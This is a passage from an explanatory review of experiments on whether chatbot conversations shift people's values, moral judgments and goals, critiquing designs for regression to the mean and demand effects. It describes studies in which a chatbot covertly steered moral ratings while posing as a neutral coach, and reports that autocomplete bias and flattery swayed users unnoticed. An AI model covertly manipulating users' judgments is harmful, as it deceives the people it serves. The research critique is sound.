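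Participants' opinions of the AI also did not identify who had been influenced. After the second round, they rated it on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its responses. Together these explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, but seven irrelevant measures would explain nearly 5% by chance in a group of 150. Each person's shift is a noisy measurement, particularly when it compares two different short forms, so the study could have missed a modest link. Still, a company could not use satisfaction ratings like these to check whether its chatbot was changing users' values.

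Finally, participants were advising strangers and had no personal stake in the outcome. Irene would probably talk for longer about her own job offer and reveal more, which could make the effect larger. But her values might also be harder to change. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's most important values are much more stable than their less important ones. Participants in the chatbot experiment initially favored social values, so the personal values that gained importance were, on average, ones they had rated lower. A conversation about Irene's family would concern something she ranks near the top of her values.

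### Why a survey straight after a chat can mislead

In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish value traits (what matters to a person in general) from value states (what matters to them at one moment in one situation). For example, someone who cares a great deal about helping others may not be thinking about it while filling in a tax return. To measure value states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it.

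The PVQ-RR is supposed to measure traits, but a person's state when answering can also affect the scores. Russo and colleagues explain that a conversation, film or song can bring certain values to mind, including some that the person doesn't usually consider important. Someone who fills in a questionnaire immediately afterwards will probably rate those values higher than they otherwise would have. This temporary activation would explain why the participants' scores rose after a discussion of careers and obligations and fell again after the next task.

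Activation isn't the only possible explanation of the timing, and some of the evidence for it has weakened. Rahman and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which people judged a man to be more hostile after seeing phrases with hostile content. *Registered Replication Report* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in a group of laboratories and found a difference of only 0.08 scale points, too small to detect routinely. A ten-minute discussion is a much stronger cue than a set of phrases, so activation remains plausible, but nobody measured it directly in the chatbot experiment.

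It's also unclear how long the shift would have lasted if participants had gone home. The third questionnaire came only about six minutes after the second round, and in between everyone had read and written about a new dilemma. The new task may have made them stop thinking about the old one.

Temporary activation could mislead a long trial. Suppose talking to a chatbot raises people's achievement ratings by 0.5 points for an hour and has no lasting effect. If 40% of the advice group answer the six-month questionnaire within an hour of a chat, the group's average will be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points too high, which matches the whole effect in the invented trial without any drift. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending the questionnaire at a set time, asking both groups not to use a chatbot for a day or two beforehand, and recording when each person last used one.

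The temporary effect may still matter, because people often consult a chatbot while making a decision. If Irene accepts the Bristol job during the hour when advancement seems most important to her, she will still have accepted it after the effect fades.

### Could brief shifts add up?

This experiment doesn't show what months of conversations would do, so what follows is conjecture. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin propose that a single event usually changes values only temporarily, because people soon return to their usual way of seeing things. Lasting change normally requires similar cues to recur and push in the same direction. Their example is a migrant who hears a new language every day and gradually absorbs the values associated with it.

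Frequent chatbot use might work in the same way. Suppose each conversation raises Irene's personal focus by 0.4 points and 1% of that, or 0.004 points, never fades. At two or three conversations a week, she would have about 65 in six months, and the lasting increases would add up to 0.26 points. No experiment with 50 people per group could detect a lasting increase of 0.004 points after one conversation, so the near-zero result in the third round doesn't rule this out.

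But if the residue also fades, halving every week, it would never build up to more than about 0.02 points. It would also stay small if Irene's conversations pushed her in different directions, towards advancement when she asked about salaries and towards her family when she asked about her parents. She might also get used to the chatbot, so that the fiftieth conversation moved her less than the first. Her scores could then jump after every chat in the early months without her values changing.

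## A chatbot told to change moral judgments, and how long persuasion lasts

Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to argue for any value, and the shift in people's scores had disappeared by the next task. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, told a chatbot to push people's moral judgments in a particular direction without admitting it, and the judgments were still different two weeks later. The immediate effect is probably real, but the two-week effect is more doubtful because a good part of it would probably have appeared even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody.

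### Five minutes of hidden persuasion

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, each of whom went through eight rounds. In each round, participants read one sentence about somebody misbehaving, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again.

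In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant. The prompt described it as a neutral ethics coach but told it to change the participant's first rating. If that rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, for instance by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer was under or asking whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it, for instance by pointing out foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. In the four control rounds, it made small talk about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

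After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated the eight acts once more online.

| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The table covers only 26 of the 47 people who came back, because the chatbot didn't argue for a stricter view in any conversation with the other 21. Among all 47, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

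Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages did move further in the direction the chatbot had pushed them, by 0.23 and 0.13 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Why high ratings fall and low ratings rise anyway

Regression to the mean is the tendency for extreme first scores to be followed by less extreme ones, even without treatment. If someone rates the manager's behaviour 8, the rating partly reflects their view of favouritism and partly chance, such as a bad mood or a memory of a bad boss. If chance made the rating unusually high, the same influences probably won't recur, so the next rating will tend to be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Teng and colleagues' chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and regression to the mean would change them in the same directions.

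The size of the movement depends on r, the correlation between first and second ratings:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, provide a plausible value for r. They asked 288 people to judge the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything in between. The correlation was 0.66, and people changed 49% of their ratings. Here is what that correlation implies for Teng and colleagues' starting averages, if 5.40 is the overall average:

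- A rating of 7.49 should fall to 5.40 + 0.66 × 2.09 = 6.78. The observed average was 6.97.
- A rating of 3.19 should rise to 5.40 − 0.66 × 2.21 = 3.94. The observed average was 4.67.

On these assumptions, regression accounts for all of the lenient change and about half of the strict one. The calculation is rough, because the dilemmas, the scale and the people were all different. If r were 0.85, regression would explain about 60% of the lenient change and 22% of the strict one.

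The flat control average does not rule out regression to the mean, because the control rounds included both acts that people had rated high and acts that they had rated low. If half of the control ratings fell from 7.49 to 6.78 over two weeks and the other half rose from 3.19 to 3.94, every rating would have regressed, but the average would have moved only from 5.34 to 5.36. The real control average went from 5.40 to 5.37.

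Teng and colleagues' persuasion index has the same weakness. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive in the persuasion rounds, but counts rises as positive and falls as negative in the control rounds. Regression to the mean therefore adds up in the persuasion rounds and largely cancels out in the control rounds.

Yu and Chen (2015) showed in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* that regression to the mean can look like persuasion. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces and told them that other students' average rating would then appear on the screen, but that they wouldn't be able to see it. A computer secretly assigned each face a group rating above, below or equal to the student's own. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings appeared to have moved towards the group ratings they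 had never seen. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

Regression and real influence can also occur together. In Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons' *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (2015), half of 54 participants saw the group's ratings and half did not. Both halves seemed to conform, but those who saw the ratings did so more. The researchers could identify this difference as the real effect because they had applied the same assignment rule to both halves.

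### What the supplementary check shows

Teng and colleagues ran a similar check. They split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below 5, and compared each set with the matching persuasion ratings. Straight after the conversation, the persuasion ratings had moved, but neither set of control ratings had changed detectably. People can remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, which leaves little room for regression to the mean. The difference is therefore good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

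For the follow-up, Teng and colleagues compared the two-week ratings with those people gave straight after the conversation, and left out the first ratings. The control ratings, which started high, fell over the two weeks (p = .005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings was narrowing, because the control ratings were falling toward the lowered ones.

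The paper doesn't report the key comparison, which is between the first and two-week ratings among those that started at the same level. Some persuasion may well have lasted, particularly towards strictness, where the change was about twice what regression to the mean predicts, even with the lower correlation.

Choosing the chatbot's direction by coin toss would have been better. The chatbot would then argue for leniency on half of the acts that people rated 8 and for strictness on the other half. Regression would affect both halves equally, so any difference between them would be due to what the chatbot argued. The coin toss would also control for the possibility that thinking about an act for five minutes makes extreme judgments more moderate, whatever the chatbot argues. A trial of life advice would have the same problem if its chatbot steered ambitious people towards their families and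 family-minded people towards their careers.

### Is a judgment about a manager a value?

Even a lasting change in these ratings may not be a change in values. Someone who starts to think about the pressure the manager was under may judge the promotion less harshly and still care about fairness as much as before. If fairness had become less important to them, they should also judge other unfair acts less harshly, including ones the chatbot never mentioned. Teng and colleagues did not test for this.

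The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Teng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the chatbot caused the changes, although regression to the mean would also produce this pattern. It doesn't look like a change in an underlying value, which would normally move related judgments in the same direction.

The punishment ratings also give little support to the idea that people's values changed. On the persuasion index, the chatbot had a modest effect on punishment straight after the conversation, but this was gone two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 before the conversation to 3.94 straight after it and 4.25 two weeks later, but only the two-week rating differed significantly from the first. When it argued for leniency, the ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues point out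 that their prompt was about immorality and that deciding on a punishment is a separate step. That is reasonable, but someone who had come to care more about the principle would probably want more punishment for breaking it.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a similar result in politics, where the effects of AI conversations on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on their behaviour. In one of its experiments, giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to change their behaviour.

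Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that single judgments reveal much about a person's lasting values, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. When people in their study judged an identical case again a week later, 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. If stable values determined these judgments, they should have stayed the same.

Questions about a person's general outlook are a better guide. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility scores by 0.19 points relative to a control group. The difference was the same 14 days later. Intellectual humility is much closer to a broad, lasting characteristic than an opinion about one manager is, although it is not one of Schwartz's 19 values and people can rate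 themselves inaccurately.

### Did people notice, and did they play along?

Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. This does not follow, because people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. It's also hard to know what participants meant by calling the neutral chatbot convincing, since it talked about cats. Researchers could test awareness directly by asking participants, after collecting all the ratings, what they think the chatbot was trying to do.

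Experiments on AI writing assistants provide better evidence that influence can go unnoticed. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's side, though most were unaware of the bias. Teng and colleagues add that the shift occurred even when the researchers had warned people about it.

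These experiments don't show whether the new attitudes lasted. They suggest that Irene could absorb a chatbot's reasons for taking the Bristol job without asking for its opinion, for example if it helped her write the application.

Participants who do notice the attempt to persuade them may also show demand effects, answering as they think the researchers want. Someone who rates an act, hears five minutes of arguments for one side and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the experiment is about, and may change their answer out of politeness. The control rounds don't remove this problem, because a chat about dogs gives participants no reason to think they are supposed to change their mind about the manager.

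As precautions, Teng and colleagues excluded psychology students and used an experimenter who didn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, so participants had less reason to worry about being judged. But the two-week follow-up questionnaire was openly part of the same study and asked about the same eight acts.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, hid the connection between their surveys and the canvassing they were testing. They first invited voters in the Miami area to join what looked like a general series of opinion surveys, with dozens of questions on other subjects. Canvassers then knocked on the voters' doors, with no apparent link to the surveys. In the treatment group, they talked for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people and asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. In the placebo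 group, they talked about recycling. Voters who wanted to please the canvasser had no obvious reason to adjust their answers in an online survey weeks later. The researchers looked for signs that voters suspected a connection and found none.

### How much of the effect remains after months

Voters in Broockman and Kalla's treatment group were still more accepting of transgender people after three months. The first follow-up survey took place three days after the visits, so we can't tell how much of the initial effect remained. Support for a law against discrimination, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.36 points higher than in the placebo group at six weeks and 0.30 points higher at three months, so about five-sixths of the six-week difference remained. Kalla and Broockman later ran three more field experiments, reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*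 (2019), and argue that exchanging personal stories without judging the other person is what helps such changes last.

Several trials have since measured how long persuasion by AI lasts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against them for about eight minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), chatbots argued for positions on British political issues. *Deep canvassing using AI* tested whether a chatbot could do the canvassers' job, in a trial on immigration with 1,111 American adults. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the longest follow-up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI with debating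 champions and professional canvassers, and they contacted people again in September 2026.

| Trial | What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Attitudes to immigrants and immigration policy | 5 weeks | 30–40% |
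| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |

The conspiracy trial is the outlier, and regression to the mean does not explain its result. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their theory at least 50 out of 100 for truth, so some fall was likely without any persuasion. But they applied the same cut-off to the control group, where belief fell by 1%, compared with 21% in the treatment group. The difference was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale, and it had not detectably changed two months later. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-ups had returned to their old belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

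A possible explanation for the outlier is that these conversations were about facts. Someone who learns why evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may never hear a counterargument, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of immigration or taxes. It's unclear whether values are more like beliefs about conspiracies or views on political issues. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, which suggests that AI has less influence on the things people care about most.

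The 14% in the 2026 trial is what remained after the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 for the later figure. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on behaviour, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

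Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained but weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may have been only politeness. If politeness accounted for 3 of the original 12.9 points, the conversations really moved people by 9.9 points, and 19% of that survived. Measured decay therefore combines people returning to their old opinions with people no longer trying to please the researchers.

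These figures all describe what remained after brief persuasion by a chatbot that was trying to persuade, not the effects of regular advice, but they show how small a lasting effect could be. If a single conversation shifted a value by 0.25 standard deviations and 14% of that shift remained after ten months, the lasting effect would be 0.035 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 12,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a few hundred people per group, researchers could detect a lasting shift only if repeated conversations added up to a much larger lasting effect than a single conversation produces.

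## Trials that followed people after advice or coaching

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the largest trial of ordinary chatbot advice, where people want help with a problem and nobody has told the chatbot to change their minds. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) first reported the trial with 2,302 British adults, who all talked to GPT-4o. A new version from August 2026 covers 6,474 adults and three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro.

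### Twenty minutes of advice about a real problem

Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about that part of their lives, such as whether their career had stalled. They discussed one problem with a chatbot for 20 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about a hobby or interest. Everyone answered questions about their mood and well-being before and after the conversation. Two to three weeks later, they answered them again and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

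In the August version, 74.6% to 79.3% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, according to 山下's (2026) Japanese news report, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*. The figure was above 65% even for high-stakes advice. Another Japanese summary, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), gives 64% for very severe problems, and by topic, 70.9% for health, 64.5% for relationships and 61.4% for careers. The topic rates are all below the overall range, so they probably cover a different set of people, but they suggest that people are least likely to follow career advice.

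In the first version, Luettgau and colleagues used an AI grader to measure how high-stakes the advice was. The grader picked out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and scored how much it would change the person's life, how hard the action would be to undo and how long it would take. Its instructions listed job applications as an example of moderate consequences, career moves as high and divorce as very high. The researchers combined the three scores and divided the result into five bands, but very few conversations reached the top one. People had only two or three weeks to act. Few could have changed careers in that time, so following high-stakes advice may often have meant taking a first step.

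The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being. Well-being rose in both groups straight after the conversation, but less among people who had discussed a problem. Two to three weeks later, both groups had returned to their starting levels. In the first version, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1, the advice group was 0.09 below the hobby group immediately afterwards and 0.02 below it at the follow-up, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.04. Any lasting effect of a single conversation on average well-being was therefore very small at most.

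That doesn't show whether people's values changed. Irene could come to care more about her career and less about living near her parents, and be just as happy as before.

### What the hobby group isolates

The hobby group is an active control. Its members also typed to a chatbot about their own lives for 20 minutes and answered the same questionnaires, so neither friendly attention nor taking part in a study can explain a difference between the groups.

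The conversations differed in more than their topic, so several things could explain a difference between the groups. The chatbot was prompted to act like a good friend or a skilled counsellor in the advice group, but only to discuss the topic in the hobby group. In the first version, replies in the advice group were about 100 words longer on average and contained advice much more often. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of raising a problem and getting a lot of advice about it. Thinking about a difficult marriage for 20 minutes could lower someone's mood whatever the chatbot recommends.

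The chatbot also gave the hobby group advice in about four in ten of its messages, so 55.4% of the group could report following it. They may have, for example, bought a different kind of paint or tried a new running route.

If researchers used this design to study values, talking about a hobby such as rock climbing could briefly raise people's ratings of excitement and pleasure. The advice group might then rate these values lower than the hobby group on an immediate questionnaire, even if the advice had changed nothing. Waiting two weeks before asking or assigning people to a mixture of neutral topics would reduce this problem.

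### How many people would have acted anyway?

The 75–79% and the 55.4% describe different actions, so the difference of about 20 points is not the share of people whom the AI's advice led to do something they would not otherwise have done. For Irene, who was advised to apply for a job, the relevant comparison is whether she would have applied without that advice, not whether someone tried a new running route.

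Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to update their CVs, and 76 do. If 50 of them would have done it anyway, the advice made a difference to 26. We cannot estimate from the trial how many people would have updated their CVs without the advice, because the hobby group did not report whether they had updated theirs.

To estimate how often people would have taken the suggested actions without the advice, researchers could have the chatbot prepare two suitable suggestions for each person and have a computer randomly choose which one to show. At the follow-up, they would ask about both actions. If people carried out 76% of the suggestions they saw and 50% of those they didn't see, the advice would have raised the rate by 26 percentage points.

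The trial contains one fairer comparison. Luettgau and colleagues randomly chose which people in the advice group got a chatbot that knew their personal details, such as their age and questionnaire answers. In the first version, 77.7% of these people said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot had less information. Both groups discussed the same kinds of problem, so this difference is better evidence that the chatbot influenced what people did, or at least what they reported. The difference is small, and the interval only just excludes zero. But a chatbot that Irene has used for six months would have far more information about her than the trial's chatbot had about its users.

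People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is some evidence that chatbots did not mostly recommend things people already planned to do, although the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was. Overall sycophancy in a conversation made no detectable difference to whether people followed the advice, but an exploratory analysis linked flattery to more following. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether people followed advice because it told them what they wanted to hear.

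These findings all rely on self-reports, and participants may misremember or want to seem cooperative. A trial by Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, shows why it's worth checking real decisions. Participants decided about a donation, with real consequences, after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisors as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the groups. This shows that people can find advice convincing without any visible effect on what they do on average. It doesn't prove that Luettgau and colleagues' participants exaggerated, because a donation is a very different decision from seeing a doctor about back pain. The effects could also have cancelled out if some advisors encouraged giving while others discouraged it.

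### Why following advice does not show a change in values

Even a perfect record of what people did would not show what they had come to want, because a person can follow a chatbot's advice without any change in what they value.

In the first case, she tells the chatbot that she would take the Bristol job if she could still see her parents every week. It suggests asking for a four-day week. She asks, the employer agrees, and she spends every Friday in Leeds. She followed high-stakes advice exactly, but she did so because it served the goals she already had, and those goals haven't changed.

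In the second, Irene is bored at the pharmacy and still plans to own one some day. The chatbot suggests that she volunteer to cover for a manager who is on leave. She does it for a change of scene, discovers that she likes running a team, and four months later gives up on owning a pharmacy because she wants to run a hospital department. Her life goal would not have changed without the advice, but the chatbot didn't argue for the new goal, and Irene did not have it when she volunteered.

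Three weeks after the conversation, Irene would say in both cases that she followed the advice. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to ask about her goals at the start and again after the new experience has had time to affect her. They would also have to include people who ignored the advice, because Irene might turn down the job and still keep thinking about the chatbot's reasons for taking it.

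Comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not would lose the benefit of random assignment, just as comparing people who changed jobs does. In the first version of the trial, well-being improved more among those who followed advice, but this was also true in the hobby group, so the improvement was not specific to advice on personal problems. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

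Luettgau and colleagues asked about 90 questions on subjects such as mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life, but none on values or life goals. Adding the PVQ-RR would have taken participants only a few minutes each time. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* shows that this kind of design is practical. Its control group talked with the same model for the same length of time about an unrelated topic, and 346 of the 400 participants completed all three rounds of questionnaires.

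### An AI coach that helped people set goals

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, came closer to measuring life goals. They asked 517 working adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their career so far, what energised them, their priorities and possible obstacles. The third discussed much the same topics with "Leon", a career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for an average of about 22 minutes. About two weeks later, participants rated their progress.

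| Group | People analysed | Progress after two weeks (1–7) | How specific the goals were (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 105 | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| Written questions | 111 | 3.34 | 0.85 |
| AI coach | 107 | 3.45 | 2.04 |

People with the AI coach made more progress than people with no support (d = 0.33), but not clearly more than the written-questions group (d = 0.08). The groups were small, so the true difference between the coach and the written questions could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35. Without the written-questions group, readers might have credited the chatbot with an effect that mostly came from spending 20 minutes thinking. Rahman and colleagues' experiment on value scores had no such group.

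The analysis leaves out 194 of the 517 people, who failed attention checks or didn't come back. The dropout rate after the first session was similar in all three groups, but different kinds of people may have left each one. The groups also rated progress on different goals. "Apply for two management posts by the 30th" is easier to assess than "move my career forward", so the AI coach may have changed how people judged their progress as well as how much they made. It doesn't seem to have steered them towards easier goals, since the groups rated their goals about equally difficult.

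The AI coach and the written questions differed most clearly in accountability, meaning how much people felt they would have to answer to someone for their progress. Schimpf and colleagues estimate that this feeling added 0.15 points of progress. That estimate deserves little weight, because the two groups' progress differed by only 0.11 points overall, which could be due to chance.

Still, accountability could affect goal drift by keeping people working toward goals they would otherwise drop. Irene may be losing interest in a promotion, as people often do, but keep pursuing it because a chatbot asks her about it every week. That would be an induced shift, although a questionnaire would show no change in her goals.

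### Did the goals become more their own?

Psychologists use the term self-concordance for how far a goal is a person's own, as opposed to something they pursue because of pressure or guilt. The usual method asks people to rate four reasons for pursuing a goal, and then calculates:

self-concordance = (enjoyment + personal importance) − (pressure from others + guilt or shame)

If people rate each reason from 1 to 5, scores run from −8 to 8, as in the AI coach trial. Suppose Irene wants to apply for the Bristol job and rates enjoyment 3, importance 4, pressure 2 and guilt 4. Her score is (3 + 4) − (2 + 4) = 1, so her own reasons barely outweigh the others.

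Schimpf and colleagues expected that talking about priorities would lead people to goals that were more their own, or "self-concordant", but self-concordance scores were similar across groups. The average was 1.91, and no two groups differed by more than 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that everyone had chosen their own goals anyway, which left little room for improvement, and that self-concordance may matter more over months than over two weeks. The groups were also too small to rule out a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

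In an exploratory analysis, 70 of the 107 people with the AI coach had included at least one goal from outside work, although the task was to set career goals. Their goals were more self-concordant than those of the other 37 (d = 0.44). The conversation may have helped some people notice what they cared about, or people who already knew what they wanted may have been more willing to ignore the instructions.

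Self-concordance measures how well a goal fits the person who holds it now, so we couldn't tell from even a large rise whether people's values had changed. A low score can indicate that someone feels pushed into a goal. But if months of advice led Irene to care more about achievement, a management job would fit her new values, and she would score high because she could truthfully call the goal her own.

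Comparing the goals themselves would be more informative. Coders could mark which value each goal serves without knowing which group the person was in. If 45% of goals in the AI group were about getting ahead and only 30% in the written-questions group were, then unless the difference was due to chance, the conversation must have influenced what people chose. Random assignment makes this comparison possible even though nobody recorded participants' goals beforehand. To show goal drift, researchers would have to ask people to list their goals again months later, without the coach's help.

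### What friends and family can add

Apart from the transcripts and written goals, all the data in these trials came from participants' reports about themselves. An older trial of a coaching app also collected reports from people who knew the participants. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, recruited 1,523 adults who wanted to change some aspect of their personality, for instance to become more conscientious or less anxious. Participants chose the change they wanted, and an app with a chatbot coach helped them work towards it for three months.

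People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves higher on it by the end (d = 0.52), and those who wanted less rated themselves lower (d = −0.58). Friends, relatives and partners also saw increases, but smaller ones (d = 0.35), and did not clearly see the decreases (d = −0.22). The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

The control group waited only one month before getting the app, so the three-month figures compare people with their earlier selves. Some of the change could therefore be regression to the mean, for instance if people signed up to become more organised after an unusually chaotic few weeks. Friends could see that improvement too, so their ratings don't rule this out.

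Their ratings are more useful against response shift and politeness. If a chatbot has changed what Irene means by "successful", her sister probably still reads the word as she did before. Her sister also has less reason to please the researchers. Here is how a trial of AI advice could interpret the two sets of ratings:

| Person's own ratings | Friends' ratings | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
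| Change | Change | The person's values changed, or the friends are repeating what the person told them |
| Change | No change | Response shift, politeness, or a change that friends can't see yet |
| No change | Change | The person behaves differently, perhaps because of a new job, but wants the same things |

Values are harder for friends to judge than traits such as punctuality. Irene's sister can see that Irene works late, but not whether she wants a promotion or is afraid of losing her job. Researchers should ask the same friends at the start and at the end, in both groups. They should also avoid telling the friends who received AI advice. Friends will sometimes find out, so it's worth asking them at the end which group they think the person was in.

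Unlike Irene, Stieger and colleagues' participants had also said in advance how they wanted to change. People who ask a chatbot about a job offer haven't usually asked it to make them more ambitious. In a trial, researchers could still ask everyone at baseline which values they would like to matter more or less to them. If Irene had said in January that she wanted work to matter less, and by July it mattered more, researchers would know that she had moved away from what she originally wanted, without relying on how she felt about it afterwards.

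## Trials of repeated conversation over days and weeks

Researchers have also run trials in which people talk to a chatbot repeatedly over periods of five days to four weeks. The trials described here measured how people came to feel about AI, about other people and about asking either for advice, but none measured whether people's values or life goals changed. They are closer to Irene's six months of advice than a single conversation is, but they also give people more chances to drop out, which can distort the results.

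### A month of daily conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the longest of these trials. Their analysis covered 981 people, each asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The personal group got a daily prompt about their own lives, such as what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group got prompts on topics such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. The open-ended group talked about whatever they liked. The researchers also varied whether people typed or spoke.

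In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the trial to study whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. On the first and last days, participants could tick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference. Over the month, the share who chose a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

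More people changed their answers than these figures suggest. The reported test statistics imply that about 17% of participants started choosing a chatbot and about 11% stopped.

The results by topic are more informative:

| Daily topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
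| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% is only a before-and-after change, so the difference between the personal and non-personal groups is better evidence. Both groups used the same chatbot for about five minutes a day, so this difference isolates the effect of what they talked about. It can't show the effect of chatbot use itself, because everyone in the trial used one. But the non-personal group hardly changed, which suggests that daily use alone doesn't make people want to confide in ChatGPT.

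People in the personal group may have learned that ChatGPT gave better emotional support than they had expected. In Shi and colleagues' single-session experiments, five minutes with an empathetic chatbot made people rate its emotional support much more highly (d = 0.91). Someone who learns this may prefer to take their worries to a chatbot without changing what they want from life. It's also unclear whether the new preference lasted, because the final survey came at the end of the 28 days, when people had just stopped their daily chats or were still having them.

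### Groups that started out different

On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If each group had about 327 people, random assignment would produce a gap this large between two particular groups less than once in a thousand trials.

Another possible explanation is that people who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot dropped out of the personal group, leaving those who were keener on AI from the start. Or some participants may have known their topic when they answered the first survey. Comparing everyone's first-day answers, including those of people who later left, would help show which explanation is right.

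The size of the estimated effect depends on how researchers deal with the head start.

| Method | Calculation | Effect of personal topics on choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the last day only | 43.2 − 19.0 | 24 points |
| Adjust for first-day answers | 24.2 − 0.34 × 11.4 | 20 points |
| Compare the changes | 11.6 − (−1.2) | 13 points |

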